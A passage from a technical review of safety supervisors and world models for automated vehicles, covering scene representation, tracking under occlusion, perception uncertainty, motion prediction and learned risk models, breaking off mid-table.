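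Tracking too little is usually a worse mistake than tracking too much, and it is harder to notice. Ma and colleagues observe that once a model has omitted the hidden areas, the conflicting road users or the space for recovery, no later risk calculation can reliably reconstruct them. In their example, a guardrail and a vehicle in the next lane together leave no room to swerve. Two scenes may look almost alike and lead to the same short-term trajectories, even though only one leaves the car room to escape. If the description doesn't record that room, the assessment will rate the two scenes the same.

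This asymmetry is a reason to err towards keeping things, but it doesn't justify keeping everything in full detail. *Safe Perception* (2022) describes a monitor that runs beside the main perception software and is meant to miss no safety-relevant object. At minimum, it must detect the closest object in every lane within the relevant zone. It only has to establish that something is there, not measure its dimensions accurately. A safety world model can likewise keep less detail about some things than others. For the cyclist 40 m away, a position, a type and a top speed are enough to repeat the reach test in the next cycle. For the hidden area, the model needs the edge nearest the lane and the kinds of road user that might be inside. It needs a heading, a speed and an estimate of the possible error in each only for the pedestrian on the pavement, who could be in front of the car within 1.7 s.

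## Describing the present situation and how uncertain it is

Engineers need a format for recording what the model must track. Moment B is the hard case because a plain list of detected objects has no entry for the hidden space behind the van.

### Object lists, grids, maps and graphs

Sanchez (2022), in *A World Model enabling Information Integrity for Autonomous Vehicles*, compares the formats in use for describing the situation. An object list stores each road user as a box or polygon with a type, a position and a speed. It is compact and makes prediction easy, because the software can move each entry forward in time. Its weakness is the *closed-world assumption* that anything absent from the list does not exist, so any space without an entry counts as free, even if no sensor could see into it. Under the *open-world assumption*, a missing entry means it is unknown whether anything is there.

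A free-space map records the area that the sensors have confirmed is clear, usually as a polygon seen from above. Some versions also mark whether each edge of that area is an obstacle or the limit of the sensors' view. In moment B, the side of the van would be an obstacle edge, and the line of sight past its corner would mark the limit of the view. But the map contains no objects, so the software can't use it to predict how objects will move.

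An occupancy grid divides the surroundings into cells and stores the probability that something occupies each one. A probability of 0.5 may mean that no sensor has seen the cell, or that the lidar detects free space there while the radar detects an object. Evidential grids distinguish these cases by storing missing evidence and conflicting evidence separately. Grids hold far more data than object lists. A square of 100 m by 100 m with 20 cm cells has 250,000 cells to update in every cycle, whereas a list of 20 objects with ten numbers each has 200 values.

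None of these formats records who has right of way, so the car also needs a detailed map of lanes, junctions, signs and traffic rules. Lanelet2, a map format for automated vehicles, has one layer for physical things such as lane markings, another for lanes and the rules attached to them, and a third for how the lanes connect. Once the software has assigned a cyclist to a lane, it can look up who has to give way. It can store the answer in a graph, with road users as nodes and relations such as "follows" or "must yield to" as links, or in an ontology like the one in Haupt's framework.

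| Format | Free space | Unknown space | Right of way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object list | Only by assuming that gaps are free | No | No |
| Free-space map | Yes | In some versions, as an edge where the view ends | No |
| Occupancy grid | Yes | Yes, if it stores ignorance separately | No |
| Lane map with traffic rules | No | No | Yes |
| Graph or ontology | Only if areas are entities | Only if areas are entities | Yes |

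A safety world model therefore needs more than one format, with links between them. Sanchez notes that current interaction models connect road users with one another but leave out areas. In moment B, the relation that matters is between the ego vehicle and an area, the hidden strip beside its lane. Sanchez's Lane Grid Map divides the lanes of a detailed map into cells and can mark the hidden but probably free patches mentioned in the previous section. It also adapts the cells to errors in the car's position and perception, so that the map does not mislead the planner. The system runs in real time on experimental cars in the French city of Compiègne. For moment B, a grid like this would also have to cover the pavement and the parking strip, because the pedestrian would be standing there.

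### Scene, situation and scenario

Engineers long used the terms *scene*, *situation* and *scenario* loosely. *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving* (Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues, 2015) reviewed the competing definitions and proposed one for each term. A *scene* is a snapshot of the surroundings. It includes the road and other fixed things, everything that moves or could move, the abilities and states of those taking part, and the relations among all of these. A *situation* is what a particular vehicle has to consider at that moment to choose its behaviour. The vehicle derives it from the scene by selecting what matters for its goals and adding information such as the likely intentions of others. A *scenario* is a sequence of scenes over time, linked by actions and events. According to *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic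 System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020), these definitions became the basis for those in ISO/PAS 21448, the specification for dangers that arise without a malfunction.

An earlier definition allowed a scene to last several seconds, the length of an overtaking manoeuvre. Ulbrich and colleagues rejected this because software would then have to determine when the manoeuvre ends and the next scene begins, which is unnecessary if a scene is a snapshot.

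Their main example is a cyclist on a separate bike lane, riding towards a junction in the same direction as an automated car. If the car is going straight on and the cyclist cannot leave the bike lane, the cyclist is part of the scene but may be left out of the situation. If the car has to turn right across the bike lane, the cyclist is part of both the scene and the situation. The cyclist 40 m away in the previous section, whom the model lists but makes no predictions about, is also in the scene but not yet in the situation.

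A safety supervisor has to make its own selection from the scene because its goals differ from the nominal channel's. For example, the nominal channel may drop the cyclist because it plans to go straight on. If a fault then occurs, the supervisor may plan to pull over to the right, across the bike lane.

### What can be wrong with an entry

A scene can be complete and exact in a simulator, but on the road it is always incomplete and partly wrong. Ulbrich and colleagues add that even if several vehicles pooled their observations, they would still have only a combination of partial views. They give the example of a statue, which perception software can mistake for a pedestrian standing still. The software can also mistake a motionless pedestrian for part of the scenery.

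Each entry in the record can be wrong in four ways, and each error has different consequences:

- *Existence.* There may be nothing there, for example if a radar echo came from a manhole cover.
- *Class.* The object may be a cyclist and not a pedestrian, which changes how fast it could move and how badly a collision would injure somebody.
- *Position.* An error of half a metre can put a pedestrian in the lane or on the kerb.
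- *Speed and direction.* The present position may be right and the predicted one wrong.

A single confidence value does not show these differences. Suppose the record contains "pedestrian, 0.7", 20 m ahead in the lane. This could mean a 30% chance that the lane is empty. It could also mean that somebody is certainly there, with a 70% chance of a pedestrian and a 30% chance of a cyclist. In the second case the car has to brake for either one, whereas in the first, braking hard would be unnecessary three times in ten.

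Some measurements fit no entry in the model, because the software cannot classify or track them or because they come from a kind of object that nobody considered during design. Ulbrich and colleagues observe that many systems ignore such measurements, although they may matter for safety. It is safer to create an entry with an unknown class. The model can then still record where the object is and, as with the misclassified scooter, assume the highest plausible speed.

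### One update of a tracking filter

A car estimates an object's position and speed from many noisy measurements, usually with a *Kalman filter*. The filter predicts where the object should be, then takes a value between this prediction and the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is more certain.

In moment A, the filter has been following the car ahead. It predicts a gap of 16.0 m for this cycle with a standard error of 0.4 m. The sensor measures 15.5 m with a standard error of 0.2 m. The weight of the measurement is

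K = 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.8

so the new estimate is 16.0 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 15.6 m. Its standard error is √((1 − 0.8) × 0.4²) = 0.18 m, which is smaller than that of either source alone.

The filter also corrects the speed, although the sensor measured only distance. If the gap is smaller than predicted, one likely reason is that the car ahead is slower than the filter assumed. The covariance measures how strongly the errors in distance and speed go together. If it is 0.08 m²/s, the speed correction per metre of deviation is 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4 per second. The deviation of −0.5 m therefore changes the estimated relative speed from zero to −0.2 m/s, which means the filter now estimates that the gap is closing slowly.

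A vehicle that measures only the distance to the car ahead can be slow to notice braking. If the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks by only 3 cm in the first 0.1 s, far less than the sensor's standard error of 0.2 m. It takes about 0.37 s to shrink by 0.4 m, twice the standard error. That is most of the 0.5 s the ego vehicle has for its whole reaction. Radar helps because it measures the closing speed directly, and this has already reached 0.6 m/s after 0.1 s. Brake lights also help if the description of the situation includes them.

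The filter's standard errors are accurate only if the engineers' assumptions are. In this example, the standard error is 0.18 m whether the measurement deviates from the prediction by 5 cm or 5 m. Engineers therefore usually add a check that rejects implausible measurements or starts a new track for them.

### When the object disappears behind something

A pedestrian walks along the pavement at 1.5 m/s and disappears behind a parked van. No measurements arrive, so the filter can only predict, and its uncertainty grows. If the standard error was 0.2 m in position and 0.5 m/s in speed, the standard error in position after 2 s is √(0.2² + (0.5 × 2)²) = 1.0 m. This assumes that the pedestrian keeps walking in the same direction. A pedestrian who turned and ran at 3 m/s could be 6 m from where they disappeared after the same 2 s.

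A worse error is to conclude that the pedestrian no longer exists. Suppose the detector finds a visible pedestrian in 90% of images, and the model assigns a 95% probability (odds of 19 to 1) that this one exists. The detector then finds nothing in three images in a row.

The detector overlooks a visible pedestrian in only one image in ten, so an image without a detection is ten times as likely if nobody is there. Each such image divides the odds that the pedestrian exists by ten. The odds fall to 1.9 to 1, then to 0.19 to 1, and after three images, or 0.3 s, the model's probability that the pedestrian exists is about 2%.

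That conclusion is right on an open pavement, but not when a van blocks the view. The detector then reports nothing whether or not the pedestrian is there, so the misses are not evidence either way and the probability should stay at 95%. The tracker can only distinguish these cases if it has data on which area is hidden, which is one reason to link the object list to a grid or free-space map.

Not seeing a pedestrian where one should appear can be informative. A pedestrian who walks behind a 5 m van at 1.5 m/s should reappear after a little over 3 s. If nobody has appeared after 6 s, the pedestrian has probably stopped or turned, possibly towards the road. A tracker that deletes the pedestrian's track after a fixed number of missed detections loses this warning. If the pedestrian then steps out, the tracker has to start a new track without any speed history. Lost tracking history also played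 a part in the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

The model shouldn't keep a hidden pedestrian's track forever, because the pedestrian may have gone into a shop. After some time, the track adds nothing to the general assumption that somebody could be behind any parked van, so the model can drop it and keep only the hidden area in its description of the scene.

### How conditions change trust in perception

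The calculation above assumed a 90% detection rate, but a camera that finds 90% of visible pedestrians at noon may find far fewer on a rainy night. *Uncertainty wrappers* estimate during the drive how reliable perception is under the current conditions. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes them as software that surrounds a perception network, treats it as a black box and estimates the probability of one particular error, such as misreading a traffic sign.

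The wrapper covers errors from the network's own limits, from poor input and from use outside the intended area. It can use GPS to check the area, for example whether a network built for German signs is being used in Germany. It handles poor input with a decision tree that sorts driving conditions such as rain and fog into groups with similar error rates. Engineers measure these rates on calibration images not used to train the network. Because the tree is readable, an expert can check whether its branches make sense.

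The wrapper also gives more cautious estimates for groups with less data, such as rare conditions. If the network misread none of 300 calibration images in light rain, its true error rate there could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. With only 30 images and no errors, the upper bound is 9.5%.

Schneider and colleagues report that the estimated error probabilities are often so high that the car would take countermeasures too often. Combining several images of the same object can lower them, but the result depends heavily on the method. If three images of a sign have error probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05, multiplying them gives 0.001, taking the lowest gives 0.05, and taking the highest gives 0.20. Multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent, which they rarely are, since dirt on the lens, for example, affects all three images. Taking the lowest tends to select estimates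 that are too optimistic. Taking the highest is cautious but loses the benefit of having three images.

Groß and colleagues instead train the decision tree on four features of the series: its length, the share of readings that agree with the current combined result, the number of different readings and the accumulated certainty of those that agree. If eight of ten images are read as a limit of 50 and two as a limit of 80, the share is 0.8 and the number of different readings is two. They tested this on 1,307 image series from a German benchmark, each showing one sign as a car approaches. They added artificial rain, darkness, haze, dirt and other defects in combinations that match historical weather data and real street locations. Combining the readings made sign recognition more accurate, and using the four features improved the uncertainty estimates.

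A traffic sign is an easy object for this method because it stands still and its class never changes. The wrapper also depends on the tracker to detect when a new sign appears, because it must then clear its memory. For a safety supervisor, the biggest limitation is that the wrapper gives estimates only for objects the network reports, so it cannot warn of a pedestrian the network missed.

### A network of causes for automated parking

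Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, start from the hazard instead of a neural network's errors. They study automated valet parking, in which the driver leaves the car at a drop-off point and it parks itself. The car must not collide with a pedestrian while moving, and its emergency brake depends on the network that detects obstacles.

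They first list the abilities the car needs, such as detecting an obstacle, and the conditions on which each depends. They then use a hazard analysis and a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces an accident back to combinations of causes, to turn these conditions into measurable attributes with limits. For example, rain counts as heavy from 0.77 cm an hour, and fog is in the densest of five classes when visibility is below 60 m.

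The fault tree becomes a Bayesian network, with each event as a node and the logical links as probabilities. Where two causes must coincide, the network multiplies their probabilities, and where either is enough, it calculates the probability that at least one occurs. Experts provide the first values, which simulation data can refine. Further nodes represent how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios, how thoroughly engineers have tested the detector, and how much its output varies when the software randomly switches off parts of its neural network, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. During the drive, the car supplies the weather, road type and its speed, and the Bayesian network returns a confidence score for the detector.

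Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated this in the driving simulator CARLA, where the software produced scores as the weather changed. They give no figures for how well the scores match the detector's actual errors, so readers can't tell whether a score of 0.9 deserves more trust than one of 0.6.

They also used decision trees to refine the operating limits from simulation runs, but an expert has to check the resulting rules. One published rule excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h from the permitted domain. Another, for the same light, fog and sun conditions, allows speeds above 56.64 km/h if no more than 1.84 cm of rain falls per hour. Driving faster doesn't help a car detect pedestrians, so the rules probably reflect gaps in the simulated data.

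Both methods also depend on measuring the conditions correctly. If the car judges fog from the same camera image it uses for detection, a bad image may spoil both the detection and the warning that it is unreliable. Detecting unfamiliar situations, for which no condition has been listed, is a separate problem.

### The car's own state

The description should also include the ego vehicle. Nolte and colleagues call this part the *self-representation*, the set of explicit models a system has of its own properties. It includes the vehicle's shape, dynamics and capabilities, and the limits that faults currently place on braking, acceleration and steering. The car may choose only actions that would not risk a collision in its surroundings and that it can carry out safely in its current state.

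In one example, two automated cars are at a junction, both due to go straight on. One has lost its view to the rear. It can continue almost normally, but it should not brake hard because it cannot tell whether anyone is close behind. The other cannot see to its left, where one arm of the junction lies, so it must stop. The effect of losing one field of view therefore depends on the car's planned manoeuvre and its position.

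Losing sensor coverage has much the same effect as an occlusion. If the right-hand camera fails, the vehicle cannot see the pavement, just as it cannot see the space behind a van, and the same grid can mark the pavement as unknown. Ulbrich and colleagues likewise include both field of view and occlusions among the observer's abilities.

A brake fault lengthens the stopping distance, as the wet road did earlier. If the guaranteed deceleration drops to 3 m/s², the necessary gap in moment A rises from 13.5 m to 29.9 m, so the present 16 m gap is too short.

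Faults in the brake system can trigger a warning, but tyre grip is harder to determine. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² shows only that the road supports at least 2 m/s². The car might need special manoeuvres to identify such values (Nolte et al.). But braking sharply in traffic to test grip is itself risky, so in practice the record will often contain a cautious assumption about grip based on temperature and rain.

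### How much a supervisor can share

The supervisor could build this record from its own sensors or take it from the nominal channel. Schneider and colleagues draw a single perception component that feeds both the normal driving function and the risk management, while Törngren and colleagues give the supervisor additional, independent sensors. Sharing perception saves hardware and computing time and gives the supervisor the best perception in the car.

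A supervisor that uses the nominal channel's object list can still detect some types of error, for example that the planned path leads too close to a listed car, that the planning software has crashed or that the vehicle is not following its own plan. However, it cannot detect a pedestrian who is missing from the list.

Suppose the nominal channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and a simpler supervisor with its own sensors misses one in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100,000 cases. If the supervisor instead relies on the nominal channel's object list, it can't catch these misses, and the rate stays at one in 1,000. Now suppose the channels are separate, but one in ten of the nominal channel's misses has a cause that also defeats the supervisor, such as low sun shining into both cameras. Both then miss about one pedestrian in 9,200. The supervisor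 still helps, but far less than it would if the errors were independent, and making it more accurate in good light would hardly improve the result.

Two channels with separate software can still fail together if they use the same camera, or if the same glare blinds their separate cameras. A radar or lidar with its own simple software fails for different reasons. Two networks trained on the same images may also share weaknesses, even if they run on different computers. If both channels use the same lane map and roadworks have moved a lane, both will place a cyclist in the wrong lane.

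The supervisor can still safely accept every object that the nominal channel reports, because an additional object can only make it more cautious. It should not accept a report that an area is free, or that an object its own sensors have detected is only a plastic bag, because such a report removes a reason to brake. Accepting every reported object adds the nominal channel's false alarms to the supervisor's own. If each channel causes one needless braking in 1,000 hours, the car brakes needlessly about twice in that time.

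## Predicting what is likely to happen

The situation description gives current positions and speeds, with their errors. The situation prediction has to project these at least 2.8 s ahead, the time the ego vehicle needs to stop. *A survey on motion prediction and risk assessment for intelligent vehicles* (Lefèvre, Vasquez and Laugier, 2014) sorts prediction methods by what they assume about drivers. Physics-based models assume only that vehicles obey the laws of motion. Manoeuvre-based models assume that each driver is carrying out a recognisable manoeuvre, such as a right turn. Interaction-aware models also assume that drivers respond to one another. The classification predates most of today's neural networks, but it is still useful for identifying the assumptions built into each of them.

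### Carrying on at the same speed

The simplest physics-based model assumes constant velocity. If a car is at position *x*₀ and drives at speed *v*, its position after *t* seconds is *x*₀ + *vt*. Other models assume constant acceleration or a constant rate of turn. More complete models also calculate tyre forces, but they need internal data about other cars that the ego vehicle's sensors can't observe.

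In moment A, the tracking filter knows the position of the car ahead with a standard error of 0.18 m. Suppose its standard error for the speed is 0.5 m/s. Drivers also speed up and slow down a little, so we can assume an acceleration of zero with a standard error of 1 m/s². If these errors are independent, the standard error of the predicted position is

σ(*t*) = √(0.18² + (0.5*t*)² + (½ × 1 × *t*²)²)

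The table compares the prediction with what happens if the driver brakes at 6 m/s² from the start. All positions are distances from where the ego vehicle is now.

| Time | Predicted position | Standard error | Position if the car brakes | Deviation in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 30.0 m | 0.7 m | 27.0 m | 4.1 |
| 2 s | 44.0 m | 2.2 m | 32.0 m | 5.4 |
| 2.8 s | 55.2 m | 4.2 m | 32.3 m | 5.5 |

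After 2.8 s the braking car has stopped 5.5 standard errors short of its predicted position. If the errors followed a normal distribution, this would happen about once in 50 million cases, but drivers brake hard far more often than that. The distribution describes small variations around steady driving but not emergency stops.

Engineers could assume a standard error of 3 m/s² for the acceleration, which would make braking much less surprising. However, the standard error of the car's predicted position at 2.8 s would then be about 12 m, and the model would give a surge forward the same probability as braking. If they widened the sideways error in the same way, the model would predict possible collisions with cars simply driving in the next lane.

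Monte Carlo simulation does not need to assume a normal distribution. The software draws many random values for acceleration and steering, calculates a trajectory for each and discards those that are physically impossible. However, many draws are needed to capture rare events. If the car ahead has a 1 in 1,000 chance of braking hard, about 90% of simulations with 100 trajectories will include no hard braking.

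Lefèvre and colleagues conclude that physics-based models are limited to predictions of less than a second. These models can't anticipate that a driver will slow down for a turn or because of a vehicle further ahead. Less than a second is too short for the ego vehicle, which takes half a second to react.

### Recognising the manoeuvre

A manoeuvre-based model first estimates which manoeuvre the driver is performing and then predicts a trajectory that fits it. One method groups recorded trajectories from a location into typical patterns and finds the pattern closest to the path the car has driven so far. Another classifies the manoeuvre from features such as speed, distance to the junction, turn signals and the driver's head movements.

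Suppose moment A takes place 30 m before a side street and the car ahead starts to slow down. From experience, 20% of cars turn right here. Among those that turn, 70% slow down at this point, compared with 10% of those that go straight on. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this car will turn is

0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.64

The model therefore predicts that the car will either turn right slowly, with a weight of 0.64, or continue down the street, with a weight of 0.36. It has to keep these futures separate because averaging them would put the car on the pavement at the corner, where it is least likely to go.

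Such a prediction can hold for as long as the manoeuvre lasts, which for a turn is several seconds. It fails if the driver does something for which the model has no pattern, or something familiar with unusual timing. A fixed set of typical trajectories handles waiting at a stop line badly, because drivers wait for different lengths of time. Patterns learned at one junction can be reused only at junctions with a similar layout. Classifying manoeuvres from general features avoids this restriction.

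Models can also learn dangerous manoeuvres if there are enough examples, but few of these manoeuvres are common enough. Lefèvre and colleagues describe a project that used radar and cameras to record tens of thousands of trajectories at one junction. The data included enough red-light violations for the researchers to model that behaviour separately.

The main weakness of manoeuvre-based models is that they predict each vehicle's motion without considering the other vehicles. The driver ahead may not intend to turn or stop, but may still brake because another vehicle cuts across their path.

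### Drivers who respond to one another

Interaction-aware models predict combinations of manoeuvres. Suppose an oncoming car at the same junction wants to turn left across the path of the car ahead. Taken alone, the oncoming car is equally likely to turn now or wait. The car ahead has a 90% chance of carrying on and a 10% chance of braking. If the two drivers ignored each other, the probability that the oncoming car turns while the car ahead carries on would be 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%.

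In reality, the turning driver has to give way and nearly always does. The model can express this by multiplying the probability of the conflicting combination by a small factor, say 0.02, and rescaling all four combinations so that they add up to 1 again:

| Combination | Drivers independent | With the factor | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns now, car ahead carries on | 0.45 | 0.009 | 0.016 |
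| Turns now, car ahead brakes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.089 |
| Waits, car ahead carries on | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.805 |
| Waits, car ahead brakes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.089 |

The probability of the conflict is now 1.6%, and the probability that the car ahead brakes has risen from 10% to 18%, which matters to the ego vehicle 16 m behind it. But the result depends heavily on the factor. If it were 0.1, the probability of the conflict would be 7.6%. The model needs an estimate of how often drivers fail to give way, and that rate may differ between junctions.

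Some methods rely on a cruder assumption, that drivers tend to avoid collisions when they can. When matching vehicles to typical trajectories, they penalise pairs of trajectories that would lead to an unavoidable collision, so safe futures always come out as more likely than dangerous ones. This improves predictions of ordinary traffic, but it is questionable for a safety supervisor, which has to handle the cases in which someone does not avoid the collision.

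Most models of this kind in the survey are Bayesian networks extended over time. In one by Lefèvre and colleagues, the traffic situation determines what a driver is expected to do, which influences what the driver intends to do. They tested it at junctions, in simulation and with real cars, and found that including interactions improved the assessment.

Interaction-aware models can predict further ahead than physics-based models and are more reliable than manoeuvre-based ones. In 2014 their main drawback was computing time. Ten road users form 45 pairs, and Lefèvre and colleagues considered computing all their possible trajectories incompatible with real-time risk assessment. A common shortcut was to assume that the surrounding traffic affects the vehicle of interest but is not affected by it.

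### Networks that predict several futures

Neural networks have since taken over much of this work. A typical trajectory predictor takes the tracks of all road users and the lane map as input, and outputs perhaps six possible trajectories for each vehicle, with a probability for each. It learns manoeuvres and interactions from recorded traffic, so engineers don't have to define them. Training usually corrects only the trajectory closest to what really happened, because correcting all six would pull them towards the average, which in the turning example lies on the pavement.

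Researchers usually score such networks by the distance between the predicted and actual positions. The average displacement error is the mean of this distance over the prediction horizon, and the final displacement error is the distance at the end. If a network predicts several trajectories, only the best one counts. The miss rate is the share of cases in which even the best trajectory ends more than a set distance, often 2 m, from the actual position.

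Averages like these can hide the cases that matter for safety. Imagine 1,000 recordings of moment A, with the car ahead braking hard in one of them. Predictor P never predicts braking. Its final error is 0.5 m in 999 cases and 22.9 m in the other, so its average is 0.52 m. Predictor Q always includes a braking trajectory, and its error is 0.55 m in every case. P has the better average, but a car relying on it would have no warning of the emergency. The miss rates are 0.1% for P and 0% for Q, a difference that is easy to overlook.

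Scoring only the best trajectory also ignores the probabilities. Q would get the same score whether it gave the braking trajectory a probability of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion, but a supervisor that multiplies probability by severity would compute very different risks in the two cases.

According to Ma and colleagues, this problem is hard to solve with more data because safety-critical events make up a rapidly shrinking share of the recordings as traffic scenes become more complex. Researchers call this the curse of rarity. Developers can show the network the rare cases more often during training, but they then have to correct its probabilities. If they repeat each braking case 100 times, the network will predict a probability of about 9% for braking when the true probability is 0.1%. Dividing the predicted odds by 100 corrects this.

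### Rolling the scene forward for each plan

Learned world models can produce a different forecast for each plan the ego vehicle might follow, whereas a trajectory predictor normally produces one forecast whatever the vehicle does next. *A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Wang and Yang, 2025) defines such a model as a function that takes recent camera images and lidar points and returns the next state of the scene and the next part of the ego vehicle's trajectory. The state can be an occupancy grid, a view from above (which loses detail about height), a point cloud or an image.

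For planning, the network usually compresses the scene into a short list of numbers, the *latent state*. It then applies the same step again and again:

next state = *f*(current state, ego vehicle's action)

For ten candidate plans of ten steps each, the network computes 100 small states, which takes much less computation than generating 100 images. Because each step starts from the previous prediction, an error in the first step affects all the later ones.

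*SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the road users separate in this state. Its network starts from 256 typical trajectories for the ego vehicle, selects 128 that look reasonably safe and builds a small world for each, containing that trajectory and the surrounding road users. It then adjusts the movements in each world to fit one another. For every road user and time step, it estimates the probability that no collision occurs, so an engineer can see who is likely to be hit and when.

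Kim and colleagues tested their model on NAVSIM, a benchmark with recordings of real traffic in which the software plans the next 4 s. The chosen plan led to a collision in 61 of 12,146 scenes, or 0.5%. They describe their safety scores as approximations based on the model's own predictions, not as formal guarantees. To get one score per plan, they multiply the probabilities of safety for every road user at every time step, which treats each step as a separate chance of a collision. With ten road users and eight steps, a probability of 99.9% for each user at each step gives only about 92% overall. This may work for ranking plans, but a supervisor could not compare the result directly with a risk threshold.

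The benefit of a risk map depends on how accurately the risks are predicted. *Driving on Registers, Reasoning on Risk* (2026) describes a planner that uses a map of the risks posed by obstacles, lanes and moving road users. NAVSIM's planning score combines measures of collisions, staying on the road, progress, safe distances and comfort. The planner scored 0.9367 without the risk map, 0.9400 with a map predicted from sensor data and 0.9506 with a perfect map. The predicted map therefore provided about a quarter of the possible gain. The paper identifies forecasting moving risks over several steps as the main remaining limitation.

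### RiskWorld: which object will become dangerous?

*RiskWorld* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned world model for a narrower task, closer to a supervisor's job. Its network estimates the probability that each detected object will become dangerous to the ego vehicle, based on a forecast of how the relation between the two will develop, but it does not plan.

RiskWorld takes as input the last 16 frames (0.8 s) from a front camera, the tracks of up to 64 objects and the ego vehicle's motion. V-JEPA 2, a large video network that remains unchanged during training, extracts features from the images. RiskWorld combines these features with each object's position, motion, size and type, then uses attention to relate the objects to the ego vehicle and to one another.

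After that, the network rolls a latent state forward for each object over 60 steps, or 3 s. During training, this state has both a random and a deterministic part, because the same present can lead to different futures. At each step, the network uses the state to compute the object's position relative to the ego vehicle, its distance and a risk value between 0 and 1. It also gives each object an overall score and flags objects that score above 0.70. Li and colleagues trained the network on the recorded futures and on labels for the object that became dangerous, but at test time it receives only the past and present.

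The evaluation of RiskWorld used RiskBench, a collection of 6,916 scenarios simulated in CARLA. Some contain conflicts with other road users, some contain collisions or static obstacles, and some contain no interaction. The evaluation compared RiskWorld with 13 other methods, some of which appear here. Precision is the share of flagged objects that were dangerous, recall is the share of dangerous objects that were flagged, and F1 combines the two. The false-alarm rate is measured on the scenarios without interaction.

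| Method | How it finds the dangerous object | Overall F1 | False alarms | Recall in collision scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range rule | Flags everything within 10 m | 53.6% | 15.2% | 62.4% |
| Kalman filter | Simple motion prediction, then a geometric check | 46.7% | 18.8% | 58.1% |
| QCNet | Learned trajectory prediction, then a geometric check | 46.4% | 14.5% | 45.4% |
| FLaRA, adapted | Predicted video features | 61.8% | 4.1% | 41.5% |
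| RiskWorld | Predicted relation to the ego vehicle | 63.0% | 2.1% | 40.4% |

QCNet, a modern learned trajectory predictor, did no better overall than a Kalman filter, and two other learned predictors, Social-GAN and MANTRA, did slightly worse. All of them did worse than the rule that flags everything within 10 m. More accurate trajectories evidently don't help much if the software then applies a crude geometric check to them, or if they are more accurate overall but not in the dangerous cases.

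RiskWorld has the best F1 and the fewest false alarms, but in collision scenes it flagged the dangerous object less often than the Kalman filter did. Its warnings there were usually right, with a precision of 91.5%, but it missed many dangerous objects. Its F1 in these scenes, calculated from precision and recall, is 56%, compared with 59% for the Kalman filter and 66% for the range rule.

Timing is part of the explanation, because the evaluation counts every frame and a late warning therefore counts as a series of misses. In collision scenes, the dangerous object's average score was 0.139 three seconds before the critical moment and 0.771 at the critical moment, when it ranked above all other objects in 98% of these scenes. RiskWorld therefore usually identifies the right object by the critical moment, but a car that needs 2.8 s to stop needs the warning earlier.

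RiskWorld recognised fewer dangerous objects at greater distances, with 76.7% recognised within 5 m, 66.7% between 5 and 10 m and 25.0% between 10 and 20 m. If the ego vehicle is driving at 14 m/s when it detects a stationary obstacle 10 m ahead, it covers 7 m before the brakes act and hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s. A threshold below 0.70 would produce earlier warnings but more false alarms. Li and colleagues chose the value with the best F1, which gives missed objects and false alarms similar weight, but a lower one would probably suit a supervisor better.

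Six reduced versions of RiskWorld were tested to find out which parts contribute to its result. Removing the video features lowered the overall F1 from 63.0% to 50.6% and raised false alarms to 21.3%. Replacing the step-by-step forecast with a direct prediction of the future lowered F1 by only 2.8 points. In collision scenes, five of the six reduced versions did better than the complete network. RiskWorld's performance seems to depend more on recognising what is in the image than on forecasting how the relation develops, although the forecast does reduce false alarms.

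In a further test, a planner received only the objects that RiskWorld had selected. It collided in 1.1% of the scenes with conflicts and 24.2% of those with obstacles, but had no collisions when it received all the objects. Even when it received only the correctly labelled dangerous object, it collided in 5.3% of the obstacle scenes, so the software can't safely drop the other objects once it has identified the most dangerous one.

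All the data come from simulation. Li and colleagues name severe occlusion as an open problem. RiskWorld scores only objects that the tracker already lists, so it could not warn of a hidden pedestrian in moment B.

### RaWMPC: learning from deliberate mistakes

Recordings of good drivers contain few collisions, so a network trained only on them has little chance to learn what leads to a collision. Sun, Xue and colleagues (2026) address this in *Risk-Aware World Model Predictive Control for Generalizable End-to-End Autonomous Driving* by training their system, RaWMPC, in a simulator. It sometimes picks sequences of steering, throttle and braking that its own world model rates as dangerous, and learns from what follows. The share of these choices rises to 30% during training.

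On the road, the system would predict the outcome of ten candidate action sequences over ten steps. For each sequence, it would add up the predicted probabilities of violations, weighted by severity (10 for leaving the lane, 15 for ignoring a traffic sign and 30 for a collision), and subtract the progress made. It would then choose the sequence with the lowest score. Later steps count less because their predictions are less certain. A 20% chance of a collision adds 6 to the score in the first step but only 0.75 from the fourth step on. This is reasonable for a planner that will soon recalculate, but risky for a supervisor, because immediate braking may already be the only way to prevent a collision several steps away.

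On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 difficult routes in CARLA, RaWMPC completed 70.5% successfully, against 69.1% for the best earlier system in the comparison. When Sun and colleagues trained it only in sunshine and tested it in rain, it did better than three other systems, but its success rate was only 10.8%. Adding rain to the training data raised the rate to only 15.0%. Training on simulated crashes made the system more robust than its competitors, but not reliable in bad weather.

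### What would happen if the car braked

A supervisor chooses between letting the nominal channel continue and stepping in, usually by braking. To compare these options, it needs a prediction for each, because other road users will react differently. The driver behind has to brake if the ego vehicle does. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb may take a slowing car as an invitation to cross, so braking can make a crossing more likely but less dangerous.

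Ma and colleagues distinguish between predicting what usually follows an action and knowing what an action would cause. Recorded data show only the outcome of the action that the driver took. The response to any other action was never observed. An invented set of 10,000 recordings shows how misleading this can be:

| | Driver brakes hard | Driver carries on |
|---|---|---|
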